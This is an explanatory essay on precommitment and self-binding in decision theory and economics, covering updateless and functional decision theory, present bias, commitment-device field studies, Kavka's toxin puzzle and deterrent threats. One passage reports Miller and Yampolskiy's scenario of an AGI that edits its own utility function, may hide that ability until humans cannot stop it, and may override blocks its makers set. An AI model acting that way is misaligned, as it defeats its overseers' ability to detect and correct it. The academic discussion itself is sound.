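# Precommitment, updateless decision theory and why agents would bind their future selves

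## What it means to bind a later self

To bind a later self is to act now so that the later self will do something it might otherwise not choose. Precommitment is binding done before the choice arises, by limiting what one will later be able or willing to do. A saver joins a pension plan that penalizes early withdrawals. A smoker tells all her friends that she is quitting, so that a relapse would embarrass her. A general burns the bridges behind his own army so that the enemy knows his troops will fight rather than retreat. The idea entered economics in 1956 through two unrelated articles. Thomas Schelling wrote about bargainers who gain by making it harder for themselves to back down, and Robert Strotz wrote about consumers who want to impose today's plans on a more short-sighted future self.

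People pay to lose options, and in some situations a clear-headed agent would pay to avoid information. This seems odd, because an extra option should do no harm to someone who chooses well and can simply ignore it. A similar argument applies to information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility will always accept free evidence that may bear on its decision, a theorem that Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. But the case for extra options assumes that whoever faces the option later will use it as the present chooser would want, and that nobody else acts differently because the option exists. Binding a later self becomes attractive when one of those assumptions fails.

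### Causal and evidential expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent by its beliefs, which they write as probabilities, and by a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what the agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes this as

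EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

where the sum runs over every way w the world might be, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) stands for the agent's confidence in w given the act a. "Given" is ambiguous, and the two best-known decision theories part ways over how to read it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In the notation of MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the agent maximises

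E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

where D is the decision, d is one of the available acts and Obs is everything the agent has observed. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act from outside, which cuts its ties to whatever would normally have produced it, so the act carries no information about its own causes. A causal decision theorist wondering whether to vote asks what one more ballot will do to the count.

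Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops the "do":

E[U | D = d, Obs]

An evidential decision theorist picks the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. In the voting case, she also counts her own vote as evidence about whether people who think like her will vote. For most decisions, the two formulas rank the same act highest, because most acts give no important evidence about anything beyond their effects.

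### Judging the act or judging the policy

Both formulas contain Obs, so both kinds of agent judge an act in the light of everything they have seen so far. An agent could instead judge a policy, which is a complete rule saying what it does after each thing it might observe, and judge it by its prior, the probabilities it holds before it makes the observations in question. The prior value of a policy π is

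V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × E[U | o, π]

A policy's expected value is the sum, over all possible observations, of the probability of each observation times the agent's average payoff after making it. Choosing the policy with the highest expected value usually leads to the same acts as waiting and choosing the best act after each observation. The two methods agree if the policy doesn't affect which observation the agent makes and the payoff after an observation depends only on what the agent does there.

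A predictor, meaning anyone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, can break the agreement. Suppose an agent faces two glass boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full; otherwise it is empty. An agent who sees it full can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the full one. Causal and evidential decision theorists would all take both boxes, because they can see the contents and leaving $1,000 behind neither causes nor indicates anything good.

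The calculation is very different before the agent sees the boxes. An agent with the policy of always taking both finds a full box 1% of the time, so it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent with the policy of taking only the second box when it is full, and both when it is empty, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal or an evidential decision theorist would therefore accept a binding precommitment to leave the $1,000 behind, if offered one before seeing the boxes. The agent's preference changes once it looks, even though its utility function stays the same.

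Such an agent lacks dynamic consistency, which means it may not later want to do what it earlier planned to do. This may surprise readers who know Peter Hammond's standard result that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the Bayesian way can plan to follow whatever path through a decision tree looks best at the start. Steele and Stefánsson present this result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as an argument for being that kind of agent. But the chance events in Hammond's trees have fixed probabilities, and nobody fills a box based on a forecast of what the agent will do at the next branch.

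An agent that foresees its own inconsistency has to decide whether to plan around it. Meacham gives the example of a drinker who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes she will give in and drink if she goes. Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6, and a drunken evening 0. A naive chooser assumes she can follow any path through the decision tree, so she goes to the bar for a sober evening and ends up drunk. A sophisticated chooser plans around what her later self will choose. She works backwards from the bar, rules out the sober evening because she would not stay sober, and stays at home.

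Sophisticated choice also puts a price on binding. If a friend could reliably stop her from ordering, the drinker would get the evening worth 10, so she should be willing to give up anything short of 4 units for the service. She would be paying to lose an option, and paying a sensible amount. (Some philosophers defend a further possibility, resolute choice, in which she goes to the bar and stays sober because that was the plan.)

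### Where the wish to bind comes from

The drinker's tastes will change, or at least her later self will not act on the tastes she has now. This is the most familiar reason for wanting to bind a later self. Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), describes experiments suggesting that people and other animals discount future rewards in a way that makes their preferences flip. While two rewards are both far off, the subject prefers the larger, later one. As the smaller, earlier one gets close, its appeal grows faster and eventually overtakes that of the other. A person who means every month to start saving next month may be in this position.

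Prediction is a separate reason to bind a later self, and it applies even to agents whose preferences never change. A decision rule might fail to recommend itself for reasons that aren't flaws in the rule, such as the agent expecting to forget something, to start caring only about money, or to lapse from the rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect none of this and who will update correctly, keep their utilities and almost certainly follow the rule. Such an evidential decision theorist, facing the glass boxes, still judges beforehand that it would be better to follow some other rule.

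An agent may also want to bind its later self because of what that self will learn. Usually, if an agent learns something that makes its plan look bad, it should drop the plan, so an agent that foresees this has no reason to bind itself. The exception is a plan whose benefits all lay in a possibility that the news has ruled out. Suppose a hailstorm will destroy one of two farmers' crops, and neither knows whose. Each would rather have half a harvest for certain than gamble on all or nothing, so they agree to share what is left. After the storm, the lucky farmer knows that under the agreement he will give up half his harvest and get nothing in return. His preferences haven't changed, and he has made no mistake about the weather. But both farmers could foresee this before the storm, and both would have paid a lawyer to make the agreement binding.

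Counterfactual mugging is the purest example of this kind. A predictor asks the agent for money after a coin toss has already gone against the agent. According to the *updateless decision theory* wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this theory began, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay when asked, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

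Prediction and learning often occur together, as they do with the glass boxes. Painting over the second box separates them. An evidential decision theorist then takes only that box, because doing so is strong evidence that the money is inside, and she expects about $990,000. Seeing the contents was therefore what hurt her, and before the game starts she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the paint. This doesn't contradict Good's proof, which has no predictor. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes with or without the paint, so her loss comes from the prediction alone.

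Some stranger cases fit none of these descriptions. Meacham discusses one from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, each offer coming twice as fast as the last. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units. Taking each piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none. Her tastes are constant, nobody predicts her choices, and she learns nothing unexpected. She would still gladly bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces. But the problem arises only if there are infinitely many offers.

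### What the agent can change

One way to bind a later self is to change its options. Andreou distinguishes milder and harsher versions. The pension penalty leaves the saver free to withdraw but makes it expensive, while Odysseus cannot go to the Sirens at all because his crew have tied him to the mast. Both versions change the later self's circumstances and may leave its desires and reasoning unchanged.

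An agent can also bind its later self by changing what that self prefers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) imagines Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who is thinking of blackmailing him. If Donald would rather pay than be exposed, she gains by blackmailing him. If he becomes so proud that he would rather ruin them both than submit, she has nothing to gain and leaves him alone. Donald needs no unusual decision theory for this, because an ordinary causal decision theorist with his new utility function would also refuse to pay.

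A third possibility is to leave the preferences alone and change the disposition or rule that turns them into choices. Andreou retells a story of Derek Parfit's, based on an idea of Schelling's, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, to get rid of witnesses. So he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and staggers about declaring that he loves his children and inviting the robber to kill them. He still cares about them, but the caring no longer controls what he does, so threatening him is useless.

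Willpower is also a way of binding a later self, though it looks milder. Meacham distinguishes two things that "being able to bind oneself" might mean. An agent might have extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan, or it might have the resolve to carry out whatever it plans. Resolve alone doesn't help an agent that always follows causal decision theory. If the plan agrees with the theory, the agent would have carried it out anyway. If the plan conflicts with the theory, an agent that carries it out has stopped following the theory. Humans are rather bad at this sort of change. An AI system with access to its own code might do it by editing a file, and as MacDermott and colleagues note, others can copy or inspect that code, so AI systems may often face the accurate predictors that humans rarely meet.

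Finally, the agent may not need to alter anything, because its decision theory already has it follow the plan. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent follows the policy that looks best by its prior, even after it has learned more. Dai describes the agent as an algorithm that chooses which output to return for a given input, without a separate step for updating its beliefs. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, so it treats an accurate forecast of its choice as depending on the choice. Both kinds of agent leave the $1,000 in its glass box without having signed anything, and do as well on average as if they had.

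### Profitable dispositions and rational acts

It pays to become an agent that takes only the full box. Much of the literature on binding is a dispute over whether it follows that taking only the full box is rational for someone who can see the million and could have the extra thousand as well.

Schwarz thinks the best decision rule to build into an agent may not tell it the right thing to do in a particular case. An engineer can reasonably ask which rule would give an agent the best life overall, though the answer depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish agents that use FDT. In Schwarz's view, a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should still pay. People who would never pay may well get blackmailed less often, but this person is already being blackmailed, and nothing they choose now will change that.

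David Gauthier and Edward McClennen instead hold, according to Andreou in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that acting rationally means following the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, and that this procedure will sometimes pick an act that, taken by itself, serves those concerns worse. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* is more conciliatory, proposing to treat the updateless recommendations as cooperation with one's past self rather than as a theory of rational decision.

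Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend the standard theories differently. They argue that Eve's ruin only shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, and that lacking this ability is not irrational. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with more acts to choose from, and that doing well there doesn't excuse the choices the theory requires in the original problem. It would be an excuse if every rule led to disaster without binding, but Meacham offers one that doesn't. Under this rule, "cohesive decision theory", an agent does whatever it would initially have wanted to bind itself to do, which lets Eve stop eating.

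Meacham seems right that the standard theories do badly in these cases, and that replying "she should have bound herself" does not solve the problem. But this does not show that the bound act is rational. Although taking the drug was an excellent decision for Moe, inviting an armed man to shoot one's children is not rational, even when it follows from that decision and happens to save their lives. A disposition can therefore be well worth having while the acts it produces remain irrational, and anyone who thinks it rational to leave the $1,000 behind has to explain why that act is different from Moe's.

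## Ulysses and the Sirens: a later self with other tastes

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He binds himself only because he expects the song to change what he wants. The story has no predictor. The Sirens sing to whoever sails by, and Ulysses gains nothing from their knowing about the ropes.

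Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, put Ulysses' order to the crew at the head of a theory about ordinary consumers. Suppose a woman works out the best way to spread her spending over the coming years, and everything then turns out as she expected. Will she keep to the plan? Strotz showed that she generally won't, because of how she discounts the future, meaning how much less weight she gives to later pleasures. She might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. But if she gives it little weight because it is months away, the weight will grow as the months pass. Write λ(d) for the weight she gives to a pleasure d days away. She can count on keeping to her plans only if

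λ(d) = k^d

for some constant k, so that every extra day of delay shrinks a pleasure by the same proportion. The relative weight of any two future dates is then the same whenever she looks at them. Strotz supposed that most people are born discounting differently, with too much weight on whatever is close at hand.

### Present bias in numbers

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11. It values today's rewards in full and multiplies the value of all later ones by 0.5. Economists call this present bias and write β for the multiplier. On day 1 the two rewards are worth 5 and 7.5, so the agent wants to wait for the 15. On day 10 the smaller reward counts as 10 and the larger one still counts as 7.5, so the agent takes the 10.

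On day 1, the agent would pay up to 2.5 for a device that makes its later self wait. On day 10 it would pay up to 2.5 to get out again, so the device works only if escaping it costs more than that. A fine of 3 for taking the early reward would work if the agent had to pay it immediately. If the fine were due the next day, the agent would count it as only 1.5 and take the 10 anyway.

Impatience alone doesn't produce this conflict. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every day of delay is far more impatient than the present-biased agent, but it prefers the 10 on day 10 and on every earlier day, so it has no reason to bind its later self.

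Strotz thought a person who foresees the conflict can either precommit or plan around her own disobedience, like the drinker who stays at home. He found many examples of precommitment, including Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, joining the army, and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the difference. He was puzzled that people don't precommit more. He answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they also make sacrifices to keep their options open.

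Jon Elster named a 1979 essay after the Sirens. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2009) recalls trying in that essay to characterise self-binding and to illustrate it with human and animal behaviour. On the definition that Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, attributes to Elster, an agent commits itself when it acts now in order to have fewer options later, and doing so is easier than making the right choice unaided. Elster insists on removing options because he holds that preferring the bar to going home just means choosing the bar when both are open. If that is right, nobody can choose against her own preference by force of will, and only an external constraint, such as Ulysses's rope, will help.

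### Removing the option or changing the taste

Strotz had noticed that upbringing can serve the same purpose as precommitment. Parents teach children to be thrifty, and sometimes this changes only their behaviour, so their original discounting still leads to occasional splurges and binges. In other cases, Strotz thought, the training changes their tastes, and as adults they have no wish to binge and no reason to precommit.

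The agent in the example could get its 15 either by locking away the 10 or by arranging for its day-10 self to count both days equally. The two methods lead to different results if the reward on day 10 unexpectedly turns out to be 20. An agent that has locked it away is stuck with 15, but one that has changed its taste takes the 20, as its earlier self would have wished. It also doesn't spend day 10 wanting a reward it can't have. However, a changed taste affects every choice it bears on, including some the earlier self never thought about, while a lock affects only one.

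Software might be able to choose its tastes, which humans can rarely do. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, that can edit its own utility function. The AGI divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 at once and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it will take the 16.

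Miller and Yampolskiy propose to fix this by changing the divisor to 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the edit. If the agent makes the edit on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1 and the rewards are again worth 8 and 10, so the agent waits. In effect, it keeps judging everything from the point of view it had on Monday. It also grows more patient as m increases, because an extra day matters little when the divisor is already 1,000.

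AI theorists usually expect an advanced agent to protect its utility function, since an agent with new goals will do less for the old ones. Stephen Omohundro, who made this argument, allowed an exception for edits that lead others to treat the agent better. Miller and Yampolskiy apply the exception to the agent's own later selves, whose behaviour it also wants to influence. By contrast, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a certain kind of self-modifying agent will never choose to change its utility function or its discounting. That agent edits itself only if the edit strictly increases value by its existing standards, which is impossible if its later self would already choose as it now wishes. The Monday agent stands to gain from an edit, so the two results need not conflict.

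Even so, Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why the agent might leave its preferences alone. Its makers may have blocked such edits, or it may dislike being changed. It may want to hide the ability until humans can no longer stop it. In a race to seize the resources of an expanding universe, it might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on the edit. Also, m depends on a clock, which runs slow near a black hole or at very high speed, so a later self could tamper with its own preferences by choosing where to travel.

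Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent could also bind its later self by making it less intelligent and leaving it with fewer resources and worse information, so that following the old instructions would be safer than thinking for itself. This works only if the earlier self can foresee roughly what situations will arise, and the less intelligent later self may make foolish mistakes.

### Human commitment devices

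The best-known field test of self-binding took place on the Philippine island of Mindanao, where Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a new savings account. Clients who opened one couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or a savings total they had chosen, except in emergencies such as a death in the family. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only added feature. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one, and most of them also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key.

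After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. That average includes the majority who turned the account down. The difference was only 411 pesos, about $8. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to open an account, as Strotz's theory would suggest, but a similar pattern among men was too weak to be statistically significant.

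A 28% take-up is fairly typical. According to *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a review of 14 studies of devices with penalties found take-up rates from 11% to 73%, averaging 22%. In the pawnshop experiment, only 11% of borrowers chose a loan with structured payments when it was offered free of charge.

The other 89% may also have inconsistent preferences. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, models someone with a β of 0.7 who has a chore to do. The effort costs her from $0 to $40, depending on the day, and each day of delay costs $5. She knows exactly how much she will procrastinate, but she still turns down a free deadline because it might fall on a day when the chore is very costly. If setting up the deadline costs even $5, such a person would want one in a much narrower range of cases.

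Many people also underestimate their own bias. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) estimated an average β of 0.55 among members of an American gym, who on average believed it to be 0.84. Someone with that belief, choosing between 10 and 15, would expect to value the 15 at 12.6 on day 10 and wait for it, so she would pay nothing to commit herself in advance. If her actual β were 0.55, she would value the 15 at only 8.25 on day 10 and take the 10.

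High take-up is hard to interpret too. Carrera and colleagues let 1,248 gym members choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. A member with consistent preferences has no reason to accept the condition, yet 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract made 3.51 more visits on average. But between 27% and 34% also accepted $80 on condition of going *less* often, including about half of those who had signed up to go more, so the take-up is not strong evidence that people know their weaknesses. Some people apparently misjudge such contracts or just like saying yes. Telling members their actual past attendance, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits, reduced demand for the contracts to go more often.

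Partial self-knowledge can be worse than none. Suppose the agent thinks its β is 0.6 when it is really 0.5. It expects to value the 15 at 9 on day 10, so it accepts an immediate fine of 1.5 for taking the 10, which would reduce the 10 to 8.5 and make waiting the better choice. But on day 10 it values the 15 at only 7.5, so it takes the 10 and pays the fine. John's *When Commitment Fails* describes savers in the Philippines who seem to have made a similar mistake. They chose their own penalties for missing deposits, and 55% defaulted.

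### Which Ulysses to trust

Pelc (2026) says in *Ulysses Unbound* that he likes to ask graduate students how the shipmates know whether to trust the earlier Ulysses or the later one. The answer is easy in Homer because the later Ulysses would get himself killed. With present bias, neither self's choice is fatal, so it is much less clear why the self on day 1 should overrule the self on day 10.

Miller and Yampolskiy think the definition of a utility function settles the matter, because an agent content to let its later self allocate resources differently would not have the utility function we started with. That explains why the Monday agent will want to make the edit, but the unedited Tuesday agent could use the same argument to undo it. Strotz, who was more sceptical, regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared her to a family of brothers in which the eldest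 controls the income from an estate until he dies and the next takes over. Each would like to restrict his successors with a trust, but his wanting one doesn't make it fair. Strotz also pointed out that people can precommit at the expense of their future selves, for example by going into debt for a present pleasure.

Spohn (2009), in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that the usual models, which describe a decision tree and the agent's beliefs and preferences at each point in it, leave out information we would need. Spohn tells two stories that fit the same tree. A man reading a travel brochure badly wants a €3,000 holiday, and can either resolve to book it in the morning or sleep on it and perhaps change his mind. A tourist who doesn't want any trinkets is about to pass some street hawkers, and can either ignore them or listen and perhaps change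 his mind. In both cases the agent can fix his present preference or risk losing it. Yet it seems sensible for the reader to sleep on it and for the tourist to ignore the hawkers. If so, no rule based only on the tree can be right in both cases.

Spohn offers a similar pair of stories about changing beliefs, in which one person takes a medical test and another might forget one of two possible train times. This pair is less convincing because, to make forgetting fit the same tree as learning, Spohn uses probabilities under which the traveller only ever forgets the wrong time, which would do no harm.

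Spohn thinks the models leave out the agent's own view of whether it will be better or worse placed to decide later. He doesn't say how a decision rule should use this, but Verbeek's account suggests one way. Verbeek's Ulysses is an office worker who wants to go home to Penelope and knows that he will want to join his friends when he passes their favourite bar, the Sirens. He has reason to distrust the judgement he will make at the door, so he should decide now and stick to it. In another example, Mark, who is eleven, finds girls "totally yucky" and has noticed that older boys don't. He shouldn't vow to avoid girls for ever, because what is good for him will really change. Verbeek borrows from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh the idea that an earlier self can have authority like a doctor's, which lasts only while the earlier self is better placed to judge.

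This is the most plausible reply to Spohn, but it does little to help Miller and Yampolskiy's agent. On Tuesday that agent knows everything it knew on Monday and reasons just as well. Justifying the edit would require showing that favouring today is an error, and the Monday agent favours its own today just as strongly. If the Monday agent cripples its successor instead, it does become the better judge, but only because it has damaged its successor's judgment.

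Verbeek also rejects Elster's claim that only an external constraint, such as a rope, will work. On Verbeek's view, a decision made for good reasons is itself a reason to act, so Ulysses shouldn't reconsider at the door of the bar unless he learns something new. Critics object that nobody can create a reason just by deciding. Verbeek replies with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, but only because of her decision. The example shows that a decision can create a reason, but the mother had no preference between the children. Ulysses wants a drink, and a reason that can break a tie may not be strong enough to outweigh that desire.

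## The toxin puzzle and the deterrent threat

The mother who tosses a coin for the treat has nothing against giving it to Jane. The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a harder case, in which you have good reason not to do what you decide to do, but would gain a million dollars just by deciding. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire with a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you the million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you can change your mind and still keep it.

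The scanner acts as a predictor, but it only detects what you intend at midnight, and nobody checks afterwards whether you drank. You would still want to commit in advance to drinking, because if you were sure to drink, you could really intend to.

### Why the intention won't form

Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. Intending to drink and then not drinking is worth $1,000,000 to you, intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000, and declining the offer is worth nothing. So you plan to collect the money without drinking. But if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this.

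A day's illness would be worth accepting for a million dollars, but by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change which. In both cases drinking leaves you $10,000 worse off, so you will leave the vial alone if you are thinking clearly. You can work this out tonight, and once you have, you no longer expect to drink. It doesn't help to form the intention now and plan to drop it after midnight, because, as Kavka points out, someone with that plan at most intends to intend.

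One obvious way to bind yourself would be to hire a hitman to kill you if you didn't drink. Another would be to sign a contract giving everything you own to your least favorite political party if you didn't drink. Either would give you a reason to drink in the afternoon, so you could then intend to do it. The billionaire's contract forbids these arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. You might also look for evidence that people who drink tend to get paid, but Kavka stipulates either that you are the first to receive the offer or that past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, you are gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink the toxin.

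Kavka draws two conclusions. The first is that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, much as a belief rests on evidence. You therefore can't form an intention at will, and a reward for having one may not be enough to produce it. The second is that you can have reasons to intend an act without having reasons to do it, as when the reward gives you good reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

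A few people could earn the money because they have a motive for drinking that most of us lack, so the puzzle doesn't concern them. Kavka concedes that a promise to oneself would work for someone who takes pride in never breaking such promises, and *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019) likewise sets aside masochists and people who value steadfastness for its own sake.

### A threat that has to be sincere

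Kavka had found the same structure earlier in nuclear deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It has to mean the threat, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might wipe out the human race. The nation regards these harms as conclusive reasons not to retaliate.

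Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do 100 units of harm, retaliation would do another 100, and a sincere threat to retaliate would cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 1%. Without the threat, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. With it, the expected harm is 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the nation has an excellent reason to form the intention to retaliate. But once an attack has happened, retaliating is the worse choice, because it raises the total harm from 100 to 200.

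Kavka thinks most moral philosophers have assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He rejects this for deterrent threats, because the intention affects what the rival does whether or not anyone acts on it, which he calls an "autonomous effect" of the intention. His argument relies only on the limited moral principle that when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, one should do whatever is most useful, provided this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

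The nation therefore ought to form the intention, but a rational and morally good agent can't. An agent disposed to retaliate despite conclusive moral reasons not to either doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive, in which case it isn't good, or does, in which case it isn't rational. A vengeful agent could form the intention without difficulty. Kavka concludes that a good agent may have a duty to corrupt itself by becoming an agent that would retaliate.

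It couldn't do this just by resolving to. It would have to start a causal process, such as re-education, that would change its values. Kavka compares this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Strategists had already discussed handing control of the weapons to people known to be vengeful, or to a machine, and Kavka points out that one's own altered future self could serve the same purpose. This is binding by a change of preferences, like Donald's pride, except that the agent thinks the new preferences are wicked.

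Kavka argues that an agent can bluff while also trying to corrupt itself, and that if enough is at stake, even a small improvement in the odds of deterrence makes the attempt worthwhile. Thomas Nagel had objected that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because an agent who is justified in doing something keeps its integrity by doing it. But Kavka thinks an agent can lose its virtue without doing anything wrong, by rightly starting a process that later makes it morally worse.

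If deterrence fails, the corrupted leader will retaliate, which Kavka thinks will be wrong. While he was still good, the leader knew this could happen. Kavka compares his risk to that of a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang and may later choose to kill someone, rather than to that of a driver who speeds to hospital and may kill someone by accident. In the deterrence example, the leader accepts a 1% chance of becoming a mass murderer to make an attack much less likely.

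Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He sees nothing inconsistent in this, because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. The people who staff the missile fields may be both their country's benefactors and "fiends in human shape", and Lewis sees no need to reach a single verdict on them.

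To implant the intention, the agent would have to give itself a desire to retaliate, so he also considers whether retaliating would then be rational. He answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy the implanted desire without serving the agent's desires as a whole. This seems right, and it means that a real change of motive can make a threat sincere without making retaliation any more sensible. Lewis doubted, though, that the paradox had anything to do with the nuclear deterrence his own country practised.

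### Gauthier on promises and threats

David Gauthier thinks it is rational to drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he assumes that an agent's aim is for its life to go as well as possible. On the orthodox view, a good way of deliberating picks whichever act best serves that aim at the time. Gauthier instead judges a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including the opportunities it opens up. An agent whose way of deliberating lets it commit to drinking gets the million, so that way is better, and drinking is rational because good deliberation leads to it.

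Gauthier asks us to imagine that the billionaire would accept a more drastic arrangement. You spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and at eight in the morning a time lock releases the toxin. This would be worth doing for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that making up your mind to drink must then be rational too, since it gets you the same money without the miserable night. An objector can grant that making up your mind would be worthwhile and still deny that drinking is rational. Gauthier replies that an agent who reasons this way has to get around its own rationality to get what it wants. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

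Gauthier thinks an agent should sometimes abandon a plan that was worth adopting. According to MacIntosh (2013), one of Gauthier's principles forbids carrying out an intention when the agent expects to end up worse off than if it had never formed it. The principle allows drinking the toxin, because being ill with a million dollars is better than never having taken the offer. It usually forbids carrying out a threat that has failed to deter, because the agent can expect to end up worse off than if it had never made the threat.

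Gauthier gives the example of a lane that he and a neighbour maintain together. The neighbour decides to stop helping, knowing that Gauthier would rather maintain the lane alone than lose it. Gauthier could threaten to let it fall into ruin. But if the neighbour ignored the threat, carrying it out would leave Gauthier without a usable lane, whereas if he had never made the threat, he would have had a lane and some extra work. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and because Gauthier can foresee this, he can't sincerely make it.

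This was a retreat from 1984, when Gauthier defended deterrence by arguing that if a threat was worth making, given the odds at the time, it is rational to carry it out when it fails. The nation in the example should then retaliate, because the threat cut the expected harm from 20 to 2. An updateless agent would retaliate for the same reason. By 1994 Gauthier thought that an agent learns something important when its threat fails, even if it had always known this might happen. It made the threat because it believed this was the best course, and it now knows that belief was mistaken. Someone who finds a million dollars in her account on the morning of the toxin has not learned that her plan was a mistake.

 

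The new rule also makes some promises impossible. Suppose Gauthier's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, so the neighbour would have to help first and trust Gauthier to return the help. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to Gauthier and a 20% chance of being worth 0. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to him, so a promise to return the help looks good, with an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, and under his rule he would then break it. The neighbour gets 10 if Gauthier returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 from working alone. He can therefore expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, so he refuses, and both miss out on a good bargain.

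Gauthier fixes this by letting agents adopt general policies. A firm might retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Carrying out some failed threats can be rational for the same reason. This reasoning excludes what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, such as nuclear retaliation, whose failure would do more harm than the whole policy could ever do good.

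Gauthier admits that a rational agent may therefore be unable to make the one threat that would save it. This weakens his case against Kavka, because he objected that rationality hinders the agent on Kavka's view, and his own view has the same problem when the stakes are highest.

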